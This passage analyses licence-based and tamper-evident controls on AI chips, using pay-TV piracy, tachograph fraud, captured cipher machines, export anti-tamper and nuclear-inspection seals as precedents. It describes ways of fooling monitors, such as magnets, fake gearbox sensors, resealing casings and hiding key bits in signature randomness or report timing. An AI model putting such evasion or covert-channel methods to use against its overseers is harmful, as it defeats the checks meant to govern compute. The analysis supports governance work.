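Cary paid $105,000 for the design of a card that he could copy. Spread over 10,000 forged cards, that is about $10 each. If every card had contained a different key, and each customer had needed a particular one, forgers would have had to extract a new key for each sale. Anderson observed in 1998 that attackers mostly chose systems whose cards contained a universal secret, and had seldom bothered with cards that held only individual secrets, such as those in mobile phones, where a forgery brought little gain.

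Pay television subscribers all received the same broadcast, so they could not each have a separate key for the picture. Engineers instead looked for ways to limit the damage from a stolen key. In the Eurocrypt system, each card held its own key plus the keys of increasingly large groups it belonged to, from a pair of cards up to half of all subscribers. To exclude a card, the operator sent a new master key encrypted for the groups that did not include that card, and replaced the group keys it held. With ten million subscribers, this took fewer than 50 messages.

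Kuhn suggested drawing each card's keys from a pool of 300, arranged in ten rows of 30, with one key from every row. If pirates opened 20 cards, they would learn about half of the keys, and the operator could distribute new master keys using only the other half. A genuine card would need replacing only if the pirates knew all ten of its keys, which would happen to 0.08 per cent of cards, or around 8,000 in ten million. Neither method would stop a paying subscriber from publishing control words.

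| Device | Secret in the holder's hands | What the holder gains by extracting it | Where the secret that opens every device is |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoCrypt card | The master key, the same in every card | The ability to make any number of cards | In every subscriber's home |
| Prepaid meter | The key of that meter | Free electricity at one address | In the utility's vending system (formerly also in local machines) |
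| Petrie's off-switch | None, only a public key | Nothing | With the licence issuer |

The meters and the off-switch keep the master secret out of customers' hands, so the issuer becomes the target. Besides requiring several parties to sign, Petrie would keep the signing keys in protected hardware and give different batches of chips different keys, much as each South African neighbourhood had its own vend key. If somebody destroyed every copy of a signing key, the chips that relied on it would stop permanently, so Petrie also wants encrypted backups in several places.

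Petrie suggests adding some blocks that use secret keys, as the meters do, in case quantum computers one day break the signatures. The issuer would have to keep a copy of each block's key, and a thief who stole all the copies could issue licences for those blocks. This is one reason to use them only alongside blocks that rely on signatures.

### A licence from issuer to chip

Suppose a regulator grants permission to compute instead of selling electricity, and each grant covers 10²¹ operations. An Nvidia H100 running at full speed would use up one grant in just under six days. For simplicity, the chip here has a single security block, although Petrie would use thousands.

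Chip 4711 has a little of its computing allowance left. Its security block has generated a random number, which begins 8c1e, and is waiting for a licence that contains it. The company sends the number to the regulator with a request for more computing. The regulator checks that chip 4711 is on its list of genuine devices and that the company has no unresolved violation. It then signs a message: "chip 4711, number 8c1e, 10²¹ operations". The company passes the message to the chip. The chip checks the signature and the number, adds 10²¹ to its allowance, and generates a new random number for the next request.

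The company cannot use the licence twice, enter it in chip 4712 or change its limit from 10²¹ to 10²². If the company blocks messages, as television viewers did, it only stops itself from receiving the next licence. The regulator has the capacity to send permissions instead of orders to stop. A million chips would need about two licences a second, or 20,000 signatures a second if each chip had 10,000 blocks, and these would not have to travel over a crowded satellite channel.

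The random number also deals with Eskom's problem of leftover tokens. A thief inside the vending system could produce tokens in advance for any meter, but a thief inside the regulator's office could sign licences only for numbers that chips had already generated. After the regulator regained control, each chip could use at most one forged licence. That licence might allow 10³⁰ operations, so the chip should reject any licence above a fixed size. Neither precaution would help if the thief had copied the signing key.

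Power failures raise the same question for chips as lightning did in South Africa. In Petrie's design, the allowance falls to zero when the chip loses power, so cutting the voltage gains the owner nothing. But an honest company may lose several days' permission in an outage and ask for it back. The regulator cannot tell whether the chip lost the allowance or used it, so if it is enforcing a limit on total computing, it has to count every licence as used, and the company bears the loss. Smaller licences reduce that loss but make the company more dependent on a working connection to the issuer. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a fallback.

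A regulator could also use the feeder meter method, comparing a data centre's electricity use with the amount its licensed chips should need. Ten thousand Blackwell chips at 1,200 watts each use 12 megawatts. Another 500 unlicensed chips would add 0.6 megawatts, which changes in cooling or workload might easily hide. As with the 30 houses, a mismatch would be a reason to send an inspector.

How much cheating a rule-maker can tolerate depends on its goal. BSkyB stayed in business while losing 5 per cent of its revenue to pirates. If 5 per cent of a million AI chips ran without licences, that would be 50,000 chips, about three times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3. Those chips might do little harm if they were spread among many companies, but a single owner could use them for a forbidden training run.

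## What do tachographs show about recording an owner who wants to cheat?

A tachograph records a truck's speed and its driver's hours. Unlike a prepaid meter, which cuts off the supply when the credit runs out, it does not stop the truck, whatever the driver does. It only produces evidence that an inspector may read days or months later, like a chip control that signs certificates about past computing but cannot stop the chip.

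Recording users who might cheat is a practice older than trucks. *Monitoring and Metering* mentions that James Watt used a sealed counter to license his steam engine patents. The counter recorded how many revolutions an engine had made. His inspectors read the counters from time to time and billed the engines' users for royalties, so a counter that ran slow would have saved the user money.

### Who gains from a false record

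The European Union limits truck drivers' hours because tired drivers cause accidents. According to the European Commission's *Social rules in road transport* (2024), a driver may drive for 9 hours a day, or 10 hours twice a week, and must take 45 minutes of breaks after at most four and a half hours of driving. A driver may drive no more than 56 hours a week and 90 hours in any two consecutive weeks. Anderson estimated in 1998 that sleep-related accidents involving heavy vehicles killed about 50 people a year in Britain, and that draconian enforcement might prevent half of these deaths.

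The haulage company owns the truck and the driver operates it, and both can gain from a false record. The European Commission's *Measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph system* (2011) puts staff costs at 30 to 40 per cent of a haulier's operating costs. A company whose drivers work illegal hours can therefore undercut its competitors. In a union poll that Anderson cites, 40 per cent of employed drivers said that someone had asked them in the previous month to exceed their hours.

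Well-informed people in Britain told Anderson that perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of drivers were persistent offenders and about half offended occasionally. The persistent offenders tended to work for particular companies. When inspectors looked closely at those companies' vehicles, 20 to 40 per cent showed signs of past tampering. One company with more than a dozen convictions had over 500 trucks, so Anderson expected well-funded attacks on any future protection.

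### What 1,060 convictions showed

For decades tachographs recorded on a disc of waxed paper, which turned once every 24 hours while a stylus traced the truck's speed. Before setting off, the driver wrote a name, the date, the starting place, the vehicle's number and the odometer reading in the middle of the disc. Drivers carried the discs from recent days, and their employers had to keep older ones for a year.

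Anderson drew on a survey by the UK Vehicle Inspectorate of 854 convictions of drivers and 206 of companies for tachograph offences.

| How the offender cheated | Drivers | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| No tampering: swapped trucks, false or missing charts | 68% | 71% |
| Interference with the sensor, cable, seals or power supply | 25% | 21% |
| Tampering with the instrument itself | 5% | 7% |
| Radio-controlled devices and the like | 5 convictions | 1 conviction |

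The most common trick in the first row, "ghosting", produces a false record from a tachograph that works perfectly. Suppose a company sends one truck a day from Dundee to Southampton and another in the opposite direction. The journey is about 800 kilometres and takes ten hours, too long for one person to drive every day, so the company should employ four drivers. Instead it employs two, who meet at Penrith, exchange trucks, put in fresh charts and drive home. If an inspector stops the Southampton driver on the way home, the driver shows that day's chart from Penrith to Southampton, the previous day's from Southampton to Penrith, and so on, as if the driver had spent every other night in Penrith. Each chart is accurate about its truck, but the driver leaves out the charts that cover the other half of each day's driving.

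A survey of convictions cannot show how common each method was, because it counts only the cheats whom inspectors caught. Radio-controlled devices are the clearest example. They were hidden in the truck's wiring and made the tachograph record a speed that was too low, or zero, until the driver pressed a button to restore the true reading. A police officer who had caught the truck speeding on radar would find a sealed and apparently well-calibrated tachograph that contradicted the radar. Only six convictions involved these devices, although police intelligence suggested that their use was spreading.

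Inspectors usually discovered tampering of any kind through the paperwork. If a driver's documents showed a trip from Dundee to Southampton but the tachograph had recorded only 600 kilometres, inspectors knew something was wrong even if they couldn't find the device responsible. The chart had to agree with delivery notes, weighbridge slips and ferry tickets, so a cheat who falsified one had to falsify the others to match.

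A tachograph record can be genuine but belong to a different journey. Commercial Motor's *Gone are the days when it was alleged you could* (2010) describes how Peter Nottley tried to escape an £80 speeding fine. He hired a second vehicle for £150, repeated the journey the next day at legal speeds, and changed the date on the new record. The court spared him prison only because of his poor health. A certificate from an AI chip can be misused in the same way unless it is tied to a particular chip, time and piece of work.

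Newer equipment did not reduce the tampering. The oldest tachographs were driven by a rotating wire cable, and anyone who jammed it was likely to break the cable or strip the gears. After manufacturers replaced the cable with an electrical sensor in the gearbox, convictions for tampering with the supply rose tenfold. One truck model had its anti-lock brakes on the same fuse as the tachograph, and many drivers disabled both to get home earlier. Chip owners might likewise tamper with a control even if doing so disables a useful feature.

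European trucks also have speed limiters, which usually take their speed reading from the tachograph. Drivers who want to go faster and drivers who want to work longer hours therefore both have a reason to tamper with the tachograph. *Monitoring and Metering* calls this a design error that is now too entrenched to change easily. A chip control that enforced export rules, training limits and tax reporting together would likewise give owners with different motives a common reason to break it.

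### The digital system, from gearbox to inspector

Digital tachographs became compulsory in new vehicles in 2006. The system works like this:

1. An approved workshop fits a motion sensor to the gearbox and seals it in place. As the truck moves, the sensor sends encrypted pulses to the vehicle unit, a recorder in the cab.
2. The vehicle unit converts the pulses into speed and distance. It can hold about a year's record of who drove and when.
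3. The driver inserts a personal smartcard, which keeps that driver's last 28 days of driving and rest. A driver who changes trucks takes the card along.
4. The haulage company copies the records to its own computers with a company card.
5. The workshop calibrates the vehicle unit with a workshop card, which can also change the clock.
6. An inspector reads the records with a control card, at the roadside or at the company's premises. Digital signatures on the records let the inspector check that nobody has altered them since the device signed them.

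The sensor and the vehicle unit need a shared key, and the designers had to assume that some fitters would take bribes. A telephone line that gave out keys to garages would have attracted fraud, as similar lines had done with codes for stolen car radios. *Monitoring and Metering* describes a solution in which a new vehicle unit accepts a key from the first sensor connected to it and then trusts only that sensor. If the sensor fails, a workshop can use its card to clear the old key and pair the unit with another sensor, and the unit permanently records each such change.

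A similar arrangement could let technicians replace the box beside an AI chip without waiting for the regulator, as long as an inspector later checked the log. The log would have to distinguish suspicious events from ordinary ones. One tachograph used the same code for a new sensor as for a power failure, so an inspector could not tell which had happened.

The signatures also puzzled the courts. Judges got a printed string of hexadecimal digits and no approved equipment to check it with, according to Anderson's slides *Does Bob Go to Jail?* (2007). Thousands of academic papers on cryptography, Anderson recalls, had ended with a judge checking a signature mathematically and sending the culprit to jail. So the police used their usual routine for evidence. They copied the data, sealed one copy in a bag in case of an appeal, and filled in a log book. Courts accepted this routine, and a regulator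 that relies on signed certificates from chips would need a similarly ordinary way to present them in court.

### Forecasts and outcomes

The British government hired Anderson in 1998 to work out what would go wrong with the digital system, which then existed only as prototypes. He returned to the subject in 2007 and for the 2020 edition of his textbook.

| Forecast in 1998 | What happened |
|---|---|
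| Ghosting would become easier while some trucks had paper charts and others had cards | The changeover took 14 years, and a driver could show a chart from one truck and a card from the other |
| Pirates would sell forged cards in large numbers | Drivers borrowed genuine cards or obtained extra ones |
| Cheats would go on attacking the sensor | They used magnets and simulated gearboxes |
| Inspectors would lose evidence they relied on | They lost the detailed speed trace and the places where journeys began and ended |
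| Control might break down on a large scale | Officials thought they spotted impossible journeys about as often as before, but found the tampering devices harder to locate |

Anderson wrote that he "mostly predicted the problems correctly", and the table largely supports him. The main exception is forged cards. He expected pirates to extract the secrets shared by all cards in the prototype system, as they had done with pay television. But *Monitoring and Metering* does not mention a trade in forged cards, and in 2011 the European Commission still said that weaknesses in the encryption might allow manipulation in future.

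Genuine cards were easy to get, so cheats probably had no need to forge them. A driver could report a card lost and apply for another in a different country, or borrow one from a friend who seldom drove. The Commission cites an estimate by European police and inspection bodies that misuse of driver cards made up around 40 per cent of tachograph fraud. National authorities can use an EU network, TACHOnet, to check whether a driver already has a card. In 2011 Portugal and Denmark had not joined it, and Lithuania answered fewer than 70 per cent of requests. Member states have had to share their data since 2018, but a driver who leaves out a middle name on one application may still get two cards.

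Interference with the sensor accounted for about another 30 per cent, according to the same bodies, though the Commission had no hard data on either share. A strong magnet could disrupt the sensor, and television programmes in several countries had explained the trick. Criminals also sold a box that imitated a gearbox. The driver moved the real sensor into the box, which could pass on the truck's true motion or a slower version of it. The sensor encrypted the false pulses as it would real ones, and the vehicle unit signed the record. Since 2012, new vehicles have needed a second source of motion data, so a cheat has to falsify both. An AI chip's guarantee processor has the same problem if it signs measurements that the owner can influence before they reach it.

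Drivers could also get rid of an awkward record by destroying the card, as Anderson had predicted. Static electricity ruins perhaps 1 per cent of cards every year, so a driver who occasionally destroys one on purpose is hard to prosecute.

The digital system lost evidence partly because it had limited storage. An inspector with a microscope could read a paper chart second by second, and experienced inspectors could often sense when one looked wrong. In the planned digital system, the vehicle unit kept detailed speeds for only 24 hours, and the card had no room for them. The signed record either showed a violation or did not. Drivers also recorded only the country where they started, no longer the town, and the Commission's 2011 assessment describes the country alone as practically useless for enforcement. A chip certificate that states only whether the owner stayed within the limit would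 leave an inspector with equally little to compare.

Opinions differ on whether the digital system was better. The Commission's assessment reports wide agreement among enforcement officials that it was a great improvement on the paper system. The assessment also calls it tamper-proof, which conflicts with its own description of the magnets. *Monitoring and Metering* concludes that the digital system was no improvement, but Anderson had criticised it from the start, and he notes that nobody had collected comparative figures on fraud.

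He also suspects that some companies fitted digital devices early because they were easier to cheat. By 2008 about 20 per cent of vehicles had them, somewhat more than expected. Many hauliers wanted digital records for managing their fleets, which could also explain the early adoption.

### Fitters and workshops

Cards and seals are only as trustworthy as the people who handle them. In the paper system, companies bribed fitters to seal the gearbox sensor so loosely that a driver could unscrew it without breaking the seal, or to calibrate the instrument to show about 90 per cent of the true speed. The authorities issued seals to workshops rather than to individual fitters, which made it harder to prosecute the person responsible.

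Digital devices made the workshops more powerful. *Monitoring and Metering* gives the example of a workshop card used to move a vehicle unit's clock from 10 July back to 8 July, which makes the entries for 9 and 10 July unreadable. The authorities chose workshops for the new system from those that served the old one, and tried to exclude any with a history of fraud, which the Commission's assessment puts at around 30 per cent. Police and inspectors still doubted some of the rest, and worried most about haulage companies that owned the workshops calibrating their trucks.

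Britain requires mechanics to pass a criminal records check before they get a workshop card. But courts often convict a company rather than a mechanic, and a wealthy owner can start a new company with somebody else as its nominal director.

Audits seldom catch a dishonest workshop, because its paperwork will be in order. Dutch inspectors found a better method. Just after a workshop has calibrated a truck, the nearest available inspector sometimes arrives and asks it to repeat the calibration. If the two results differ, the workshop has to explain why. An AI regulator could do the same with a chip that a technician has just repaired or paired with a new box. Because chips fail so often, the regulator would need many inspectors or would have to check only a small random sample.

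The seals varied in quality. The Commission's assessment found no common European standard for them, and fakes were easy to buy online. Some inspectors did not know which parts the law required workshops to seal, so some people sealed parts that did not need it to avoid fines. This made it even harder for inspectors to recognise a suspicious seal.

### Records kept by somebody else

European inspectors rely heavily on records that hauliers don't control. Italian police use data from motorway toll booths to prosecute drivers whose average speed between two booths exceeds the limit. *Monitoring and Metering* adds that trucks often park just before the booths, presumably to lower their average speed.

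In Britain, officials compare a sample of logged journeys with sightings from a national network of number-plate cameras. If a truck's record shows it parked in Penrith when a camera photographed it near Birmingham, they look more closely at the whole company. The haulier does not need to install anything and cannot tamper with the cameras.

Dutch inspectors prefer to visit the company and compare its delivery documents, timesheets and fuel records. These are less independent, since the company keeps them. Anderson remarks that many truck companies have their offices in cheap wooden sheds a safe distance from the trucks, and that these sheds may burn down when an inspector asks for the files. A company with digital records could claim a disk crash. A company working in both France and the Netherlands can also keep its papers at the French depot, out of reach of the Dutch inspectors. However,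 fuel suppliers, ferry companies and customers have their own copies of many of the documents, so a determined investigator can still reconstruct some of the journeys.

Independent records can expose only some kinds of cheating. A camera can show that a truck was moving when its tachograph recorded it as parked, but not whose card was in the slot. It would not expose a driver who had borrowed a friend's card, or the two drivers who swapped trucks at Penrith, unless officials worked out from other documents who had been driving.

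Checking a data centre's electricity use against its chips' reports has a similar limit. The meter readings would not show who had used the chips, or whether they had been used for a permitted or forbidden model. The regulator would need contracts, payment records or employees willing to talk to find that out.

### Inspectors and fines

Experienced enforcement officers told Anderson that the main problem was enforcement priorities, not technology. The EU then aimed to inspect 1 per cent of charts, but some governments ignored the target. People in the industry told him that hardly anybody bought charts in two member states. British fines were typically £50 for exceeding the permitted hours and £200 for falsification. Repeat offenders got away with it because courts did not report convictions centrally.

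Anderson thought Britain's record suggested that strict enforcement saved lives. British drivers worked longer weeks than the EU average, yet Britain had proportionally fewer fatal accidents involving heavy vehicles than any other member state. Roads, vehicles and traffic also differ between countries, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

Drivers changed how they used the tachograph depending on which country's police they were about to meet. Under the paper system, an Italian driver who normally left the chart out would put one in before crossing the Alps into the stricter German system, and a German driver going the other way would take the chart out. Digital records threatened to make this worse, because the data could end up on a computer in Rome, where the local police might ignore it. The remedy was a change in the law that now lets German police prosecute an Italian driver who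 cannot show satisfactory records for the week before crossing the border.

Until 2018, British officers could fine drivers on the spot only for offences in progress, not for earlier ones that the tachograph had recorded. Foreign drivers often ignored orders to appear in court months later. In 2018, Parliament allowed roadside fines for the earlier offences too, and the number of fines rose almost tenfold.

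The fines still vary widely. In 2011 the Commission found that the maximum for the most serious offences ranged from €58.23 in Malta to €5,000 or more in Austria, Cyprus, Germany and Ireland. Only 15 of the 27 member states had laws explicitly allowing officers to immobilise the truck.

The EU now requires each member state to check at least 3 per cent of the days that drivers work. The European Commission's *Implementation in 2021-2022 of Regulation (EC) No 561/2006* (2024) reports that states checked 4.7 per cent on average, with Romania at 21.3 per cent and Malta at 0.5 per cent, and that six states missed the minimum.

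| | 2019–20 | 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|
| Working days checked | 108.9 million | 111.7 million |
| Offences found | 2.25 million | 3.03 million |
| Share of offences involving the recording equipment | 9% | 12% |
| Officers trained to analyse digital records | 20,058 | 17,081 |
| Sets of equipment for analysing them | 13,031 | 8,336 |

Detected offences involving the equipment rose from about 200,000 to about 360,000, while the number of days checked hardly changed. The rise could reflect more cheating, better inspectors or better-chosen targets, and the category includes faulty devices as well as manipulated ones. The European Commission describes the loss of trained officers and equipment as part of a continuing decline in enforcement capacity. But its *Annexes to COM(2024)405* (2024) also records an improvement in overall enforcement and compliance since a package of reforms began to take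 effect in 2020.

Inspectors found 3.81 offences per 100 working days at companies' premises and 2.11 at the roadside, and the Commission concludes that visits to premises are more efficient. That may be true, since an inspector there can compare many drivers' records. However, the figures do not include how long each kind of check took, and the rate at premises may be higher because inspectors choose to visit companies they already suspect.

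A few well-trained inspectors might do more good for an AI regulator than many poorly prepared ones. A study cited in the Commission's 2011 assessment found that 258 British officers carried out most of their country's checks, compared with 3,500 officers in France and 5,937 in Germany. The study credited training and equipment.

### Smart tachographs in 2026

The EU's smart tachograph, compulsory in new vehicles since 15 June 2019, restores some of the evidence that was lost with the first digital devices. It uses satellite navigation to record the truck's position at the start and end of each trip, and every three hours on longer ones, so an inspector can compare these positions with the claimed route. Officers at the roadside can also read some data by radio from a moving truck, which helps them decide which trucks to stop.

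A second version, compulsory in new vehicles since 21 August 2023, also records border crossings and the places where the truck loads and unloads. Inspectors can use these records to enforce rules on foreign hauliers' domestic deliveries and on the pay of drivers working abroad, which gives hauliers more reasons to interfere with the device.

Neither version keeps a continuous record of the truck's position. Privacy law in some countries would make that difficult, according to *Monitoring and Metering*. An attacker can also jam satellite signals, or make a receiver report the wrong place by rebroadcasting signals received elsewhere.

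By late 2026 the new devices have spread well beyond new trucks. Companies had to fit the second version to older trucks that cross borders, in stages that ended in August 2025. On 1 July 2026 the rules were due to extend to goods vehicles of more than 2.5 tonnes on international journeys, including many vans. An older truck that stays in its own country may still have an ordinary digital device. Trucks last about ten years, so some of these devices could remain in use until around 2029, more than two decades after digital tachographs became compulsory.

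Evidence on whether the smart devices have reduced cheating will take longer to arrive. Member states report on enforcement every two years, and the Commission did not publish the figures for 2021 and 2022 until September 2024. In April 2026 the European Commission (2026) adopted a new reporting form, which states will first use for their reports on 2027 and 2028, due in September 2029. In a 2024 regulation, the European Union stressed that inspectors need to know the latest manipulation techniques.

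### Self-certified devices in the United States

American regulators traditionally relied on drivers' log books and checks at weigh stations. Since December 2017, most drivers who have to keep a log have needed an electronic logging device (ELD), which connects to the truck's engine and records driving time automatically. The haulage company sets up the drivers' accounts itself, and the US system has no equivalent of the European driver card, which a national authority issues.

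ELD manufacturers certify that their own products meet the federal specification and register them with the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which publishes a list of registered devices. In Europe, a manufacturer needs approval from a national authority and an independent security certificate before it can sell a tachograph. The American approach let many suppliers enter the market quickly. But manufacturers sell to the companies the device is supposed to constrain, and some of them will prefer a product that makes records easy to change. Makers of DVD players had the same incentive to make regional restrictions easy to bypass.

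In 2025 the agency removed some devices from its list, and in December it announced that it would vet manufacturers' applications more closely before listing a product. This brings the American system somewhat closer to the European one, but checking manufacturers more carefully would not stop a haulage company from creating an account for a driver who does not exist. A device may also have produced unreliable logs for years before the agency removes it, and every company that uses it then has to buy a replacement, including those that never altered a record.

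## What happens when the holder of the device is a hostile state?

A haulage company that alters its tachographs is still subject to the law. Police can stop its trucks, courts can fine it, and a dismissed driver may report it. Pay television pirates had to find customers, so BSkyB could buy forged cards, study them and broadcast messages that disabled them.

A government that broke into its own AI chips would sell nothing, so nobody could buy a sample to examine. It could order its engineers to keep quiet, and its own police would be unlikely to intervene. Some governments have laboratories that can read and rewire a chip's circuits, and can keep hundreds of people working on this for years. A few may be able to manufacture chips without any controls.

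Truck firms and pirates are still a fair guide to what companies will try. Better evidence of what governments will try comes from equipment whose designers expected a foreign state to get hold of it: military encryptors, exported weapons, and the instruments that nuclear inspectors leave in other countries' plants.

### Encryptors in enemy hands

Armies expect to lose some of their encryptors. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands, and that the secret had to be a key its users could easily change. The NSA's *Possible Damage Resulting from Compromise of Technical or Personnel of the Pueblo* describes much the same rule as general American practice over the previous 30 years, with security where possible not depending solely on guarding the machine. The agency wrote it soon after North Korea tested the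 rule by capturing the American spy ship USS Pueblo on 23 January 1968.

The ship's cipher machines took their keys in two forms. A key list gave the machine's settings for the day. A key card had a pattern of punched holes, and metal pins passing through them in effect rewired the machine. Operators changed the keys at least every 24 hours, and only a machine with an identical key could decrypt a message.

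The Pueblo carried ten cipher machines of four types, their manuals, and keys for January, February and March. The crew tried to destroy it all and mostly failed. Station HYPO's *The Cost of Capture* (2025) cites an NSA finding that up to 80 per cent of the 539 classified documents and pieces of equipment aboard were compromised. According to the Crypto Museum, the captors got one of the ship's two KW-7 teletype cipher machines intact.

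The NSA's *Report on the Assessment of Cryptographic Damage* (1969), which draws on interviews with the crew after their release, goes through the losses.

| What North Korea captured | What it could reveal | What the NSA did or concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Cipher machines and maintenance manuals | How American encryption works | No threat to future messages |
| Keys for January to March 1968 | Messages sent from 1 to 24 January | Users stopped using the keys on 24 January, and the agency had replaced all reserve keys by 1 March |
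| Expired keys for November and December 1967 | Any messages from those months that an enemy had recorded | The agency learned of the loss too late to assess the damage |
| General publications | How the United States guards its keys, and which Navy units use which machines | No direct damage, but help in choosing targets |

North Korea's specialists were competent, and the captured crew's answers saved them an estimated three to six months of analysis. But knowing how a machine worked did not give them the next day's key, so future messages stayed protected, as the NSA had intended. The agency thought the greater long-term danger was that other countries would copy American methods, which would make those countries' messages harder for the United States to read.

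The ship should not have been carrying the expired keys, or four of its ten machines, which it did not need and had no keys for. In January 1968 everyone presumed that the crew had destroyed the old keys, as Navy rules required, so nobody reviewed the messages those keys protected. By the time the crew came home, much of the record was gone. An AI regulator who hears that a chip has burned out is in a similar position. Aarne and Petrie (2025) therefore want owners to dispose of failed devices verifiably, for example by sending them to a trusted facility for destruction. They make this proposal in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a companion to their flexHEG design report.

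### The sailor who sold the keys

The rule does not protect against someone who sells the new keys. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, was selling keys to the Soviet Union at about the time of the capture. The CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case* dates his sales from at least 1967, while the U.S. Naval Institute dates them from January 1968. After Walker retired in 1976, his friend Jerry Whitworth kept supplying material. The FBI arrested the ring in 1985.

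The armed services knew that the KW-7, their most widely used cipher machine, was no longer secret. According to the Naval Institute, they assumed that the Soviets could not read the messages without the key lists. Station HYPO adds that the NSA kept a modified version in service after the Pueblo's capture and relied on daily key changes. When the NSA sent out manuals for the modifications, Walker sold a copy. Because Walker's ring supplied manuals as well as keys, it is hard to say how much the captured machines added to what the Soviets could learn.

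The NSA warned in a 1969 report that detailed knowledge of American practice would make it much easier for an enemy to exploit keys obtained covertly, if it had recorded the right messages with accurate timing.

Laura Heath, a US Army major, examined in a 2005 thesis why a single sailor, John Walker, could defeat the system that carried all the Navy's operational orders to ships at sea. She attributes this to far too many people having access to the keys, cursory background checks, and gaps between the several organisations that shared responsibility. Schneier's *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System* and Whitecaps' *Master's Thesis Analysis of Spy Case* (2005) both reproduce her abstract. Audits could not have caught Walker even in theory, because auditors count the key cards in the safe, and photographing a card does not remove it.

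Eskom suspected its own staff of issuing false electricity tokens. The equivalent danger for AI chips would be a clerk in the licensing office who issues false licences.

### Why a captured chip is worth more than a captured encryptor

Once the Americans had changed their keys, the KW-7 in North Korea was of interest mainly to engineers, because it could not read other people's messages. A captured AI chip can still compute, which is what its captor wants. To make the chip as useless to its captor, a designer has to make it stop without fresh permission, as Petrie's off-switch would. This protection is weaker than the cipher machine's, which rests on mathematics, because a missing licence stops the chip only while certain circuits are intact, and the captor can attack those circuits.

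The same difference explains why the Pueblo did not destroy itself. In its first assessment, the NSA said that automatic detonation gear was possible in theory, but that its hazards aboard a ship were generally unacceptable compared with other methods of destruction and the damage from a loss. Replaceable keys had made the loss of a machine tolerable. Losing a chip that has to keep obeying a limit is not tolerable in the same way, so the designers of flexHEG consider self-destruction despite the risk of false alarms.

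### Weapons sold abroad

Exported weapons are closer to the case of the chip, because the foreign government is the lawful owner. The United States sells aircraft, missiles and radars to countries that may later quarrel with it, resell the equipment or let others examine it. The Department of Defense therefore has manufacturers build anti-tamper protection into weapons that contain critical technology. The protection is meant to prevent, or at least delay, attempts to copy the technology, develop countermeasures or alter what the weapon can do. It also applies to weapons that an enemy captures in battle.

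Protection that only delays reverse engineering is still useful for a weapon. If a buyer needs ten years to understand a missile's guidance system, the seller may have replaced that system by then. Like the Xbox One's protection, a control on an AI chip needs to hold only until the chip is obsolete.

The seller of a fighter aircraft can also leave the most sensitive parts out of the export version, and the buyer will need spare parts and software from it for decades. A buyer caught opening a sealed unit could lose that supply. A country that buys AI chips needs less from the manufacturer after delivery, though it will probably want the next generation of chips.

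Anti-tamper protection mainly keeps secrets inside the weapon and does not usually control when the owner may fire. The Pentagon's programme shows that a government considers such protection against other governments worth paying for. But the Pentagon discloses little about its techniques, so outsiders cannot tell how often they have failed.

### Seals and cameras in somebody else's plant

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states are not diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its inspectors work in plants owned by the state they are inspecting, and the state's staff run those plants between visits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists the agency's methods: accounts of declared material, site visits, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images.

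Seals save the inspectors a lot of work. Suppose a power station stores spent fuel in 200 steel casks. An inspector can measure the contents of each cask once, put a numbered seal on its lid, and check the seals on the next visit, which is quicker than measuring every cask again. A camera can monitor the door of the hall between visits. If a seal is broken, the operator may have stolen fuel or a crane may have hit the cask, so the inspector measures that cask again.

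A seal on an AI chip has no such fallback. Inspectors can check whether fuel is missing from a cask, but a forbidden computation leaves the chip unchanged. After finding a broken casing, they can learn what the chip was doing only if the owner's other records or the reports of neighbouring chips show it. Ansari also mentions that inspectors can detect nuclear material at a border because it is radioactive, while a chip in a suitcase gives off no radiation.

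Cutting a seal reveals the tampering, so a seal fails when someone opens the container and reseals it, or fits a copy, without the inspector noticing. Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, citing work by Roger Johnston and two colleagues on the effectiveness of tamper-indicating devices. They still consider seals useful because they think a cheat would struggle to defeat them undetected on a large fraction of a data centre's chips, especially if designers combined several kinds.

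How far that argument holds depends on how long each seal takes to defeat and who is watching. If a technician needed ten minutes per casing, a team of ten could open and reseal 10,000 casings in about four working weeks. The host has the building to itself for longer than that between visits, so much of the protection would have to come from cameras. Petrie and Aarne observe that data centres usually have cameras already, but those belong to the owner. In their companion report, Aarne and Petrie propose that a trusted party install tamper-resistant cameras and that each device log when it was switched off, so that the owner would have to explain the gaps.

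### Trusted by the inspector and by the host

A monitoring instrument in another state's plant has to satisfy both the inspectors and the host, who distrust each other. The inspectors need to know that the data are genuine, current and complete, even though the host could have tampered with the instrument since their last visit. The host needs to know that the instrument reports only what the two sides agreed on. For instance, a camera that guards a row of AI chips must not reveal what computations they are doing.

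The host state needs to know that the instrument contains no spying equipment, and the inspectors need to trust its readings. Either need is easy to meet alone. If the host builds the instrument, however, the inspectors will doubt every reading, and if the inspectors bring a sealed box that the host may not open, the host cannot trust the box. Each side wants to be the last to examine the instrument before it goes into service, but only one can be.

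One solution is for the inspectors to bring twenty identical instruments and let the host pick ten at random to take apart. Both sides seal the other ten, which then go into service. The inspectors know that the host has not opened the instruments in use, and the host knows that it would probably have found a hidden transmitter if several of the twenty had contained one.

The instrument's messages need as much care as its enclosure. If the instrument encrypts its reports, the host can't tell what information is leaving the plant, so it should send them unencrypted, with a signature. But even a signature can carry a hidden message. Many signature methods use a fresh random number each time, so one report has many valid signatures. An instrument built to leak a secret could try random numbers until the last three bits of the signature matched the next three bits of the secret, which would take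 about eight attempts. If it signed one report an hour, it could leak 72 bits a day and reveal a 256-bit key within four days, even though every report was true and every signature valid.

Designers can prevent the instrument from hiding information in its signatures by using a method that allows only one valid signature for each message, because the host can check that signature with the public key. The instrument could still send information through the timing of its reports, so the host would want to control the schedule. An AI chip's guarantee processor, which sees the owner's code and data, would need all of these precautions.

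### When rivals have to build the device together

Petrie and Aarne warn that a state that helps design the device could plant a weakness in it. They also consider the danger that a rival could plant something that harms the state's own chips. A hidden timer might shut the chips down on a particular day, or the device might introduce small, unpredictable errors into the owner's work, much as the Stuxnet software sabotaged Iranian centrifuges.

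Suspicion of this kind can last for decades. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. The agency's changes to DES in the 1970s later turned out to have strengthened it against an attack that was not yet public, although its key was short. Suspicions about the other, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, proved better founded, and NIST withdrew it in 2014.

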